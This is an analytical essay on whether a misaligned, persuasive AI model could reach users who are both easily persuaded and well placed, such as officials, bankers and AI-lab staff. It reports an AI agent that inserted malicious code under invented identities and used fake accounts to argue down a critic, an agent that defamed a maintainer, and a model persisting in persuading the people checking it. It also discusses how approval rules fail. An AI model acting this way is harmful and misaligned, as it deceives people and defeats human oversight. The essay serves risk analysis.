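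Access means being able to reach something dangerous or important, such as a laboratory freezer, a water company's control system or the code of a widely used program. A single short act may be enough, so a brief lapse of judgement matters more here than with the other kinds of leverage. Access usually covers only one site, and a technician who can open the freezer may not know how to grow or spread what is inside. Software reaches further, because a change that one person approves can end up on the computers of everyone who installs the program. In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, tampering of this sort gave Russian spies sweeping access to American government networks, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026).

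People with formal authority can make others act. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, although officers have to carry it out. Most authority is much narrower. A minister may be able to suspend a safety inspection, but officials have to write the instructions, and courts, journalists or members of parliament may object within days. A single legislator has even less authority, since one vote among hundreds seldom decides a law. Relying on subordinates protects against a bad order only if they would refuse it, and armies and ministries mostly train people to follow orders.

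People with rare expertise can perform steps that others cannot, such as handling a dangerous virus safely while keeping it viable, but they still need materials, a laboratory and time. A capable model may have less use for experts than for the other groups, because it has already learned much of what they have written. It would be more likely to use their practical skill, or their assurance that something dangerous is safe.

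An audience is a fifth kind of leverage. Someone with millions of followers could start a run on a bank or turn people against a vaccine, but could not control what the followers did next, and rivals could reply in public. Because this harm adds up across people, average effects are a better guide to it than to harm from the other four kinds of leverage.

Someone with two kinds of leverage, such as a virologist with a key to the freezer, needs much less help from others, but such people are rarer than those with only one.

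### How concentrated leverage is

UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* estimates that 58 million adults in 56 markets, or 1.5% of adults there, own more than $1 million. It counts only 3,302 billionaires, 19 of whom have more than $100 billion. According to Fortune (2026), the World Inequality Report 2026 puts the richest 0.001% at about 56,000 people. The Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity* reports from the same research that this group owns three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. These figures count owners, so they leave out the treasurers and fund managers who control other people's money.

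Security clearances are a rough measure of access to government secrets. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the US congressional watchdog, estimates that about 5.4 million people were eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive post in October 2022. ClearanceJobs (2022) reports that 4.2 million people were eligible for classified information in 2019, of whom 1.3 million had a Top Secret clearance. The two totals use different definitions, so the gap does not show that the number grew. GAO also checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete, so any such total should be treated as approximate. Most clearance holders see only a small part of what their clearance would allow.

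The table shows what a response rate of one in 100,000 would mean in these groups if every member faced an attempt at influence.

| Group | People | Expected responders | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for US classified information or a sensitive post | 5.4 million | 54 | practically 100% |
| US Top Secret clearance | 1.3 million | 13 | practically 100% |
| Richest 0.001% | 56,000 | 0.56 | 43% |
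| Billionaires | 3,302 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Worth more than $100 billion | 19 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |

The figures assume that well-placed people respond at the same rate as everyone else, which may be wrong in either direction.

Which row matters depends on the harm in question. If the harm is a leak that any holder of a Top Secret clearance could commit, at least one of them almost certainly has the rare trait. If the harm would take a private fortune of $100 billion, almost certainly nobody with that much money has the trait. For many harms, the relevant group is not on any public list. It might be the few hundred people who work with a particular pathogen, or the two who can release a particular bank's reserves. A developer who argues that few users are dangerous, or a critic who argues that many are, therefore has to name the harm first. In general, fewer people can commit a graver act alone,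 which supports the developer's argument.

### When one person is enough

Suppose a company lets one employee release any payment, and a model has a 1% chance of winning that employee over. If the company requires two employees to approve, and the model's chances with them are independent, the chance of winning over both is one in 10,000. More generally, if a harm takes *k* independent people, each won over with probability *p*, the chance is *p*^*k*. For rare strong responders, where the model wins over one person in 100,000, requiring a second person reduces the chance to one in 10 billion.

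Institutions increase *k* on purpose. Dual authorisation requires two people to approve the same act. Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody controls all of it, for example by having one clerk enter a payment and another release it. Both rules are much older than AI and protect against thieves, bribes and honest mistakes as well as persuasion. They also work well at scale. If a model approached the signatories of 100,000 companies with a 0.1% chance of success each, the expected number of companies where it succeeded would be 100 if one signature were enough and 0.1 if two were necessary.

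How much protection a company gets depends on the details, as the next table shows for a 1% chance of winning over each employee.

| Who must approve | Chance that the model gets the approval |
|---|---|
| One particular employee | 1% |
| Two particular employees, who decide independently | 0.01% |
| Two particular employees, the second of whom passes half of what the first has signed without checking | 0.5% |
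| Two employees, each from a different department of 50 people | 16% |

The case in the third row is probably common. A busy manager who trusts a colleague's signature adds little scrutiny, and the chance that both sign is 50 times what the formula gives. Independence also fails if both signatories ask the same assistant whether the payment looks sound, because copies of one model share its disposition.

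In the last row, the model can choose its targets. It has a 39% chance of winning over at least one of 50 people, and it needs to do so twice. A rule requiring two signatures is therefore weaker than it looks in a large organisation where many people can sign. However, the calculation overstates the model's chances, because the two employees would have to approve the same payment. Separate copies of a chatbot could seldom coordinate that, but an agent that kept notes could, as could a first employee who went looking for a second.

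In many places, one person can still cause harm without anyone else's approval. Small organisations cannot spare a second signatory, emergencies leave no time for one, and some technical work is so specialised that nobody else could check it. One person may also be enough to cause harm by omission, as when a plant's only inspector decides not to report a fault.

The number *k* should also include only the people the model has to win over. An attack that once took a programmer, a writer and an insider may take only the insider if the model can write the program and the letters itself. Even a rule requiring two people fails if the model can pose as one of them.

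### What officials and executives ask chatbots

A chatbot can directly influence only those well-placed people who talk with it, and some do. In 2025 New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain questions that Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. According to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, he asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and the reasons ChatGPT gave included a lack of government support. He also asked which podcasts he should appear on, and began that question with "I'm secretary of state for science, innovation and technology", so a model looking for people with leverage would not have had to guess his position.

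The government replied that Kyle's use of ChatGPT did not replace his officials' advice. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, seem more cautious. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that neither had used a chatbot for ministerial work since taking office in September 2025, though both use AI privately. Kyle's former department, DSIT, confirmed in its *Response* (2025) that it held material matching a request for four other ministers' chatbot prompts, but withheld it.

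Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, volunteered that he uses chatbots "quite often", if only for a second opinion on what others have done and whether to think the opposite, according to PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*. His spokesman told critics that no sensitive information went into them, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. Withholding sensitive information limits leaks but does much less to limit influence, which comes from the chatbots' answers.

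Leaders who don't use chatbots may still read text that chatbots wrote for their staff. The Economist (2026) cites a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 44% of American state legislative staff had used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% the year before. Sobieski (2026) relays, in a message to a civic technology mailing list, a New York Times report that a Senate memo allows aides to prepare briefings and talking points with chatbots. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that AI summarises British ministers' briefings and that text from a language model has entered an act of parliament. Most of his sources are anonymous, so these claims are hard to check.

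Some of this use is trivial. Decker estimates in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* that AI largely wrote 3% of speeches on the floor of the US Congress and 26% of "extensions of remarks", written supplements that are mostly congratulations and the like. A photographer caught an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asking ChatGPT about a draft speech. ChatGPT suggested making the text "a little more emotive", but Rowe reports in *No 10 insists PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* that the suggestions apparently went unused.

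Executives report heavier use, mainly in surveys by companies that sell AI. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2026, and 64% were comfortable making decisions based on AI-generated insights, according to The Jerusalem Post. Frontier Enterprise's *AI prompts CEOs to reshape C-suite roles* reports that they estimated AI makes 25% of routine operational decisions without human intervention today and expected 48% by 2030. In a survey by the software company Dataiku, reported by Tech Observer, AI influenced more than 40 business-critical decisions a year that chief executives make personally. "Comfortable" and "influenced" are vague, and both companies benefit if AI seems indispensable. The figures are better evidence that executives accept AI advice than of how much it changes their decisions.

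*The CEO's Hidden Helper*, an article from the consultancy Korn Ferry, says that chief executives increasingly take questions about acquisitions and staffing to chatbots, often quietly, when they would once have asked their fellow executives. If true, this matters for safety because it removes people who might have objected. A decision that four or five people used to consider, each with their own doubts, may then depend on one person and a model.

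These cases rule out one objection to premise 4, that powerful people stay away from chatbots. None of the cases shows that a chatbot changed an important decision, let alone tried to steer one.

### Reaching people who are not users

An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as browsing and running programs, can also approach people who never chose to talk with it. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, went beyond the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source program, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

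Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, submitted the code under an invented name and used other invented identities to press for approval. The project separated duties by having one person propose a change and another accept it. The agent proposed the change itself and faked support for it, so it had to persuade only one person.

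It failed. A computer science student with no role in the project had spotted the code and posted a warning. Carrier Management reports that two accounts, both run by the agent, then argued in detail that he was wrong. By its account, he began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked the code with Claude and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

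This is evidence for the developer's side. The agent was capable and persistent, the target had real leverage, and ordinary caution was enough to stop the agent. But this was a single attempt on a single project. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. If the student had spent that week on something else, the maintainer would have faced the agent's arguments without the student's warning.

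The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. Of 122 runs across seven models, 10 included unauthorised actions. AISI does not know to what extent the agent believed the scenario was fictional, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The agent was also trying to complete its assigned task rather than pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

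Even so, the case widens premise 4, because a model could also reach people with leverage who are not its users. A developer who monitored only conversations with users would have missed the approach to the maintainer. AISI noticed it because the agent sent data through an anonymity network, which set off a general security alarm.

Maintainers who refuse an agent's code can also be harmed. Early in 2026 a different agent published a defamatory article about a maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular charting program, after he rejected its code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator later called it a "social experiment". Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) found that maintainers of smaller projects, which have less help and money than popular ones, fear a flood of submissions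 from agents. A volunteer who has to judge dozens of them in an evening will probably examine each one less carefully than this maintainer did.

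## Whether susceptible people are also well placed

Premise 5 of the objection is that some users are both susceptible and well placed. The volunteer maintainer whom the hacking agent tried to persuade had leverage but didn't give in, and most of the users who followed a chatbot into a delusion had little leverage.

The overlap ratio, *R*, is the share of users who are both extremely susceptible and well placed, divided by the share expected if the two traits were unrelated. Equivalently, it is the rate of extreme susceptibility among well-placed users divided by the rate among all users. If *R* is 1, a well-placed user such as a bank treasurer is as likely to be extremely susceptible as the average user. If *R* is 0.1, she is a tenth as likely, and if it is 10, she is ten times as likely.

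If *N* people use a chatbot, a share *s* of them are susceptible and a share *w* are well placed, the expected number who are both is

*N* × *s* × *w* × *R*

Suppose one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is extremely susceptible and one in 100,000 is well placed. That gives 12,000 well-placed users. If they are as susceptible as everyone else, an average of 1.2 of them would be extremely susceptible, with a 70% chance of at least one. The table shows how the result changes with *R*.

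| Overlap ratio | Expected number who are both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 10 | 12 | practically 100% |

With these rates, a developer who wanted to keep the chance below 1% would have to show that *R* is less than about 1/120.

Both rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many users are extremely susceptible, and the number of well-placed users depends on the harm in question. If one user in 1,000 were susceptible, there would be a 70% chance of at least one person with both traits even at *R* = 0.1. If only one in 100,000 were, *R* would have to be 10 to give the same chance. The overlap ratio therefore determines whether such a person is likely to exist only when the other two rates put the expected number near one.

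Researchers could in principle measure *R* by testing well-placed people directly. If they tested 3,000 and found nobody extremely susceptible, they could conclude by the rule of three that the rate in this group was below one in 1,000, and so that *R* was below 10. Showing that *R* was no higher than 1 would take 30,000 well-placed participants, but the example has only 12,000. The evidence on *R* is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns people who are only moderately influential or moderately easy to influence.

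### From the whole population to the extremes

A small correlation across a population can mean a large overlap at its extremes. The next table assumes that susceptibility and leverage both follow bell curves and that the correlation between them is the same throughout the population (a bivariate normal distribution). The rates are still one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

| Correlation between susceptibility and leverage | Overlap ratio | Chance that at least one user is both |
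|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.01 | 2% |
| −0.1 | 0.14 | 16% |
| 0 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 5 | practically 100% |
| 0.2 | 20 | practically 100% |

A correlation of 0.1 raises the expected number of people who are both extremely susceptible and well placed from one to six, even though one trait then accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other. Most psychologists would call a correlation that small negligible, and a survey of a few hundred people would probably miss it. Even at a correlation of 0.2, only about one well-placed person in 500 would be extremely susceptible, so the result doesn't require powerful people to be generally gullible.

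This calculation works only if the relationship found among ordinary people also holds at the extremes, which it may not. The most extreme susceptibility might come mainly from acute psychosis or advanced dementia, for example. People in these states seldom keep jobs that let them release a bank's reserves, so in that case *R* could be close to zero even if ordinary persuadability and leverage were unrelated.

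The reverse is also possible. Suppose leverage has no effect on almost anyone's susceptibility, but 12 of the 12,000 well-placed users have become so used to the chatbot agreeing with them that they act on whatever it endorses. *R* is then 10. If researchers recorded each trait as present or absent for all 1.2 billion users, the correlation between the traits would be less than 0.0003. A random survey of a million users would include about ten well-placed people and almost certainly nobody with both traits, so finding no correlation would be compatible with an *R* of either zero or 10.

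### Influence and susceptibility on Facebook

The largest study to compare the two traits supports a low ratio. In *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (2012), Aral and Walker reported an experiment with a Facebook application for sharing opinions about films. When someone used the application, for instance by rating a film, it sent a notification with installation instructions to randomly chosen friends of that person. Over 44 days, the application sent 41,686 notifications on behalf of 7,730 users, who had 1.3 million friends in total, and 976 friends installed it.

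Friends tend to have similar tastes, so some of the 976 would have installed the app anyway, but Aral and Walker chose the recipients of the notifications at random, which let them isolate the notifications' effect. They then estimated which characteristics made people better at influencing their friends and which made people easier to influence.

People over 31 were 51% more influential than people under 18. They were also the least susceptible age group, with an 18% lower rate of installation after a notification than people who gave no age. Married people were the most influential and the least susceptible. Men, however, were 49% more influential than women and also more susceptible, with women's susceptibility 12% lower.

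Aral and Walker used these estimates to score 12 million Facebook users on influence and susceptibility. Highly influential people tended not to be susceptible, and almost nobody scored high on both. If leverage worked like influence over one's friends, *R* would be well below 1.

But the scores come from demographic traits. All single women over 31 get the same score, which combines the estimated effects of their age, sex and relationship status. The 12 million people fall into only about 90 combinations of these traits, even counting profiles with missing details. The joint distribution therefore shows that groups with influential members tend to be less susceptible, but not whether a few people within each group are both influential and susceptible. If one user in 10,000 were both, that would be 1,200 people, too few to notice in a chart of percentages.

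The study also measured different traits from those in premise 5. Influence meant getting friends to install a free application, which requires no money, authority or access to anything dangerous. Susceptibility meant installing it, which takes a minute and harms nobody. A person who ignores notifications about films may still be very open to a chatbot that discusses his career every evening. Aral and Walker say it's unclear whether either trait is general or depends on the product or idea being spread, and that their estimates don't establish who is influential in general.

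Aral and Walker's example of how a company could use the method gives the critics some support. They picked out a user who scored high on both traits and had many susceptible friends, which made the user "a good target". Such people were rare in their data, but a marketer with the scores could find them.

### Selection and advisers

Organisations try not to give leverage to people who are easily fooled. Boards look for judgement when they appoint a chief executive, and governments investigate people before granting security clearances. A candidate who had lost his savings to an obvious fraud would struggle to become a finance director. If this screening excluded nine in ten extremely susceptible people and nobody else, *R* would be about 0.1.

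Selection happens mostly at the time of appointment, however, and people can become susceptible later. Suppose three in ten cases of extreme susceptibility begin after the appointment, for example with a bereavement, an illness or a gambling debt. Even if selection excluded nine in ten of the others, *R* would be 0.37. To get *R* much lower, an organisation would have to keep checking people it already trusts and act when they become susceptible. Selection also rewards qualities such as confidence and willingness to take risks, which may make some kinds of persuasion easier.

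The flat-tax experiment described earlier gives some support to the idea that well-placed people are harder to persuade. In both parties, the article shifted the views of policy professionals about half as much as those of ordinary participants, perhaps because the professionals already knew the tax arguments. These are only group averages, but of the persuasion experiments described so far, this one comes closest to comparing people with and without leverage.

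Advisers protect leaders in a different way. A minister with a private office, a legal department and sceptical colleagues may be as susceptible as anyone, but more people can stop her from acting on a bad idea. This protection belongs with the chance that somebody notices in time (premise 6) or the number of people whose agreement the model needs (premise 4), so a developer who also used it to justify a low *R* would count it twice. Advisers also protect only leaders who consult them, and chief executives may do so less if they now ask chatbots the questions they once asked fellow executives.

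### Who loses money to investment fraud

The common image of the typical fraud victim as elderly, poor and alone is roughly right for some frauds but not for all. The NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) compared 150 randomly chosen Americans over 45 with 165 people who had lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud. The researchers had confirmed each loss, so they did not have to rely on victims' own accounts.

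Lottery victims were older than non-victims, had less education and were more likely to live alone. Investment victims were more often male, married and well educated. Among investment victims, 69% had a college degree, compared with 37% of non-victims, and 26% earned less than $30,000 a year, compared with 44%. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, investment victims also knew more about finance. They answered 58% of eight finance questions correctly, compared with 41% for non-victims and 32% for lottery victims.

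These figures give a rough overlap ratio, using a degree as a proxy for leverage. Graduates were 1.8 times as common among investment victims as among non-victims (69% versus 37%). Because victims are a small part of the population, graduates were also about 1.8 times as likely as the average person to be victims. That is fairly high, since 37% of people hold degrees and the ratio would be only 2.7 if every victim were a graduate.

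The 1.8 may be misleading for several reasons. A degree is a poor measure of leverage. The study had only about 70 investment victims, drawn from lists that were not random, and police may be more likely to pursue large losses, which only people with money can suffer. Fraudsters may also call prosperous people more often. Those people would then be over-represented among victims even if they were no easier to persuade, and *R* is meant to measure only how easily people are persuaded. Finally, 78% of the non-victims contacted refused to take part, compared with 50% of investment victims, so the non-victims who did take part may be unusual.

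Extrapolating to the extremes makes the uncertainty much worse. If one adult in 100 were a victim of investment fraud, and education and susceptibility followed bell curves, the difference in education would imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the two. At the rates used above, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, that correlation would give an *R* of about 65. That figure isn't credible, but it comes from the same data as the 1.8.

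Later surveys by the same organisation, now called the FINRA Foundation, give mixed results. In one released in October 2025, half of the 2,861 American investors surveyed said they would invest in an opportunity that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years, a classic sign of fraud. The share who would invest differed by only four percentage points between those earning under $50,000 and those earning $100,000 or more. Knowledge mattered more, since 36% of the most knowledgeable investors would have accepted, against 49% of the least knowledgeable.

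In another study, the FINRA Foundation found that socially isolated people and those with little financial knowledge were more likely to lose money to fraud. Its research with RAND found that people who knew more about finance were better at identifying fraud. Together, the studies suggest that income makes little difference and knowledge usually helps, but knowledge did not protect the victims of one kind of fraud.

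The 2006 study offers an explanation, based on 128 transcripts of calls in which investigators secretly recorded fraudsters who believed they were talking to elderly consumers. The fraudsters used an average of 8.6 persuasive tactics per call and adapted their pitch to the person. They told a lonely widow a different story from the one they told a self-reliant man who considered himself good with money. One tactic, which the researchers had described in earlier work, is to praise the victim's expertise so that he doesn't want to ask questions that might reveal ignorance.

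*R* therefore depends on the approach as well as on the people. For a lottery scam it is probably below 1, because the victims tend to have less education and money. For a sophisticated investment it may be well above 1. A model that wanted to reach well-placed people could choose the approach that works best on them, so the relevant figure for a developer is the *R* of the best approach the model could find, provided that enough people respond to it, rather than an average over all approaches.

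### The banker who lost his bank

The case of Shan Hanes, chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, shows that someone with a great deal of influence can also be extremely susceptible. Hanes had worked for the bank or its predecessor for about 30 years, had chaired committees in banking trade associations and was a leading figure in a town of about 2,000 people. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) describes what happened.

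Between 30 May and 7 July 2023, Hanes sent ten wire transfers totalling about $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency account in his own name, then moved it to accounts that scammers apparently controlled. The scheme was "pig butchering", in which a fraudster builds a relationship with the victim, shows him false profits and persuades him to invest ever larger sums. Hanes had begun with small transactions by January 2023. The bank had $139 million in assets and borrowed from two other institutions to pay for the transfers. Regulators closed it on 28 July.

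Hanes's personal losses suggest that he believed in the investment. The Christian Science Monitor's *How the FBI helped a small Kansas town recover stolen funds* reports that he lost $1.1 million of his own money and, according to prosecutors, took $40,000 from his church and $60,000 from his daughter's college fund. The FDIC OIG's *Former CEO of failed bank sentenced to prison* reports that he made 11 transfers, pleaded guilty to embezzlement and was sentenced to 293 months in prison. The bank's investors lost $9 million.

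Bank examiners found the bank's internal controls adequate in every examination from 2017 to 2022, and noted that it separated duties and required more than one employee for sensitive tasks. A second person helped complete each transfer, as the bank's rules required. But six of the ten transfers exceeded the bank's daily limit, three of them after the board had lowered it from $5 million to $3 million, and the chief financial officer and other employees approved them anyway.

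The inspector general concluded that Hanes's position made his subordinates reluctant to question him. Two signatures were required, but in practice he controlled the second, so the fraudsters had to win over only him. The chief financial officer alerted the regulators on 21 July, two weeks after the last transfer. The money was gone by then, though the U.S. Department of Justice says the FBI later recovered $8 million. This is evidence about premises 4 and 6 of the objection as much as premise 5. A person with enough authority can weaken the rules that are supposed to contain him, and no one raised the alarm in time despite six weeks of very unusual transfers.

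The case shows that *R* is not zero, at least for persuasion by human fraudsters over several months, but it provides very little information about the size of *R*. The United States has several thousand banks, and this one became known because it failed. With one known case, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of cases runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. Bankers who fell for the same scheme but lost only their own money would not appear in any review.

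### Flattery and advice at the top

Having leverage may itself make people easier to influence. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied 451 chief executives of American companies between 2001 and 2007. They asked other managers and directors how often in the past year they had exaggerated praise for the chief executive's insight or overstated how much they agreed with him. They also compared each chief executive's view of his own strategic judgement with his colleagues' view of it.

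Park and colleagues found that chief executives with higher social status, measured for instance by board seats and membership of exclusive clubs, received more flattery. Those who received more flattery were more overconfident and less likely to change strategy when their company performed badly. According to *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012), much-flattered chief executives of underperforming companies were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs. Park and colleagues' study was observational, so another trait, such as vanity, may both attract flattery and cause overconfidence.

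A chatbot that tends to agree with its users offers unlimited flattery, which would suggest an *R* above 1. But the flattered chief executives became less likely to change a failing strategy. Flattery may therefore make it easier to reinforce a powerful person's existing plan than to give him a new one. In the Claude conversations too, users mostly brought their own suspicions and asked for confirmation. This matters for the objection because a powerful person who already leans towards something dangerous needs only encouragement, while one who doesn't may be hard to persuade.

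Research on how people use advice also supports both sides. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) ran four studies for *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*. In one, 208 people about to start business school rated their own power at work, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. Two others were experiments that changed how powerful participants felt. People with more power consistently took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the last experiment, they were also less accurate.

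If powerful people discount advice, they should discount a chatbot's too, which would lower *R*. But they also discount warnings from colleagues that might save them from a bad decision, which would raise *R*. Which effect is greater probably depends on whether the chatbot argues for or against the person's first opinion. An assistant that contradicted a confident minister would meet the resistance that See and colleagues found. One that praised his plan would not, and his confidence would make him less likely to listen to officials who disagreed.

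These participants were not very powerful. Those in the workplace survey were 28 years old and supervised seven people, on average. The experiments also tested factual judgements, where participants could adjust an estimate after seeing someone else's. That is very different from a head of government deciding whether to trust a chatbot's account of a military threat.

### Consultants who checked the chatbot's work

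An AI assistant may keep arguing when well-placed people challenge it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

The model usually defended its recommendation when consultants questioned it. It first added statistics and information to support its answer. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept to its conclusion. If they continued, it used a wider mixture of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship. The researchers concluded that a human check on an AI system can fail because the system persuades the person doing the checking.

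Walsh's account does not report how many consultants gave in or compare them with people in less responsible jobs, so it provides no estimate of *R*. Consultants at a large firm are educated and paid to examine business cases critically, but the model responded to their scrutiny with more persuasion, which makes it harder to assume that professional scepticism would end an exchange quickly. This is no reason to think that consultants are easier to persuade than anyone else. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may admit errors more readily or defend them more skilfully.

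### People with clearances who change sides

Records of espionage and fraud by insiders are relevant because they concern people whom an organisation had vetted and someone then won over, but it is difficult to turn the number of cases into a rate.

The same number of spying convictions is compatible with very different rates of successful recruitment. In an invented example, courts convict ten of the 1.3 million Americans with a Top Secret clearance of spying over a decade, or one in 130,000. If only one spy in ten is caught, there were 100 spies, or one in 13,000. Foreign intelligence services also do not approach everyone. If they approached only one clearance holder in 100, they won over 100 of 13,000 people, or one in 130, which is a thousand times the first rate. Some spies volunteer, so the rate of successful persuasion is lower. To estimate *R*, a researcher would also need the rate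 at which ordinary people give in to a similar approach, but intelligence services have no reason to approach ordinary people.

Fraud surveys give some idea of how many cases remain hidden. In the FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* (2013), 11% of respondents had lost money in what was probably a fraud, but only 4% said they had been victims when asked directly. Between 20% and 60% of the confirmed victims in the 2006 study admitted it, depending on how the interviewer phrased the question. A survey based on self-reports could therefore miss 40% to 80% of victims.

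Insiders who have broken the law have more to lose by confessing than ordinary victims do, so a larger share of their cases probably stays hidden. If well-placed people hide their losses more carefully than others, surveys will underestimate *R*. But official records could overestimate it, because investigators look harder for large losses and for breaches by people with access to secrets. None of the studies described here allows a correction for either bias.

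### How wide the range is

In studies of ordinary persuasion and fraud, the differences between better-placed people and others were no larger than about a factor of two. Policy professionals changed their views about half as much as other readers of the same article, income made almost no difference to investors' willingness to accept a fraudulent offer, and graduates were 1.8 times as common among investment-fraud victims as among non-victims. None of these studies examined the most susceptible one in 10,000 people or the best-placed one in 100,000.

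At those extremes, an *R* as low as 0.1 is plausible for approaches that work mainly on people who are acutely ill or isolated, because such people rarely hold very influential positions for long. An *R* as high as 10 is possible for approaches that suit confident, prosperous people whom few colleagues contradict, but the evidence for this is one banker's case and some studies of moderately powerful people. Values outside this range would require untested assumptions. In the example, raising *R* from 0.1 to 10 raises the chance that at least one user is both susceptible and well placed from 11% to nearly 100%.

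The uncertainty favours critics over a developer who relies on premise 5 being false. Critics have to show only that an *R* near 1 is credible, and no study of people at these extremes contradicts it. The developer would have to show that *R* is below about 1/120 for every approach the model might take, which is more than ten times lower than anything the evidence suggests. It would be easier to reduce the number of people who could cause the harm alone. If a rule requiring two independent approvals cut the number of well-placed users from 12,000 to 120, there would be only a 1.2% chance, at an *R* of 1, that one of them was extremely susceptible.

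## Staff of AI developers as a small, well-placed population

Few users of a public chatbot could help cause a catastrophe, so a misaligned model would first have to find them. AI companies also use their own models for programming and research (internal deployment), and a much larger share of those users could help cause one. Company staff include the people who choose a model's training data, control access to its weights, build the filters that block dangerous answers and decide when to release it.

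A single employee in one of these positions could do more than almost any outside user. A researcher who approves a change to the training data affects how the next model treats everyone who talks with it. If an engineer copied the weights to an outside server, the company could no longer withdraw the model. An employee who investigates complaints could dismiss those that would have exposed a manipulative model, which would make premise 6, that the harm occurs before anyone stops the attempts, more likely to be true.

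### Expected cases among 5,000 staff

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees who all use the model, and one person in 10,000 is extremely susceptible. The expected number of extremely susceptible employees is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or 39%. If all 5,000 are well placed, that 0.5 is nearly half the 1.2 susceptible and well-placed people expected among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in the earlier example.

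Many employees of AI developers are not well placed. A recruiter or an accountant, for example, usually cannot alter a model or copy its weights. The table compares the whole staff with an inner group of 200 who have decisive access. Both group sizes are illustrative round numbers.

| Rate of extreme susceptibility | Expected cases among 5,000 | Chance of at least one | Expected cases among 200 | Chance of at least one |
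|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 0.01 | 1% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.02 | 2% |
| One in 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

If staff are half as susceptible as other people, the chance falls from 39% to 22%. If instead only 200 of them have decisive access, it falls to 2%. Restricting access would therefore probably reduce the risk more than hiring people who are harder to persuade. The last row corresponds to an overlap ratio of 10, the upper end of the range that seemed plausible for well-placed people in general.

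The 2% is for one company at one moment. If six companies each had 200 such employees, the chance that at least one of the 1,200 was extremely susceptible would be 11%. New people also become susceptible as others recover, so if the state lasts three months on average, the chance that at least one of a single company's 200 is extremely susceptible at some point in a year is about 10%.

If a harmful act needs two susceptible people among the 200 who can approve it, the chance that two exist is about 0.02%. If all 5,000 employees could approve it, the chance would be 9%, so a two-person rule protects much better when few people can approve the act.

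Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a limit of success with 0.1% of people, which can be lenient for a small group. A model at that limit would succeed with an average of five out of 5,000 employees.

### How much staff use the models

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them. They thought companies might keep a growing number of systems to themselves, possibly for as long as those systems remained in use, to stay ahead of competitors. By August 2026, Anthropic had such a model, "Model 2", which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use, as relayed by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

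Staff can also use a model before the company has finished testing it. Anthropic says in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that it deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. It also accepts small-scale use of a new model before the safety assessment is complete, as long as people oversee or monitor any of the model's actions that have real effects. A persuasion test completed just before public release may therefore come too late to protect the developer's own employees.

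By 2026, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively for research, model training, security and the safeguards on released models, with and without a person directing it. Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code it adds to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the share at over 80% in May. Google reported in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, though the companies may count differently.

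Managers use the models too. Stix and colleagues quote Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella telling a podcast interviewer, "I think with AI and work with my colleagues".

The share of code that AI writes measures how much staff depend on a model but not how much it influences their decisions. A programmer may read every suggested change carefully or approve hundreds a day while barely reading them. The more work agents do without supervision, the fewer people a misaligned model would have to persuade, because it could make some of the harmful changes itself. Influence over staff matters most for decisions that humans still make, such as granting access or approving a release.

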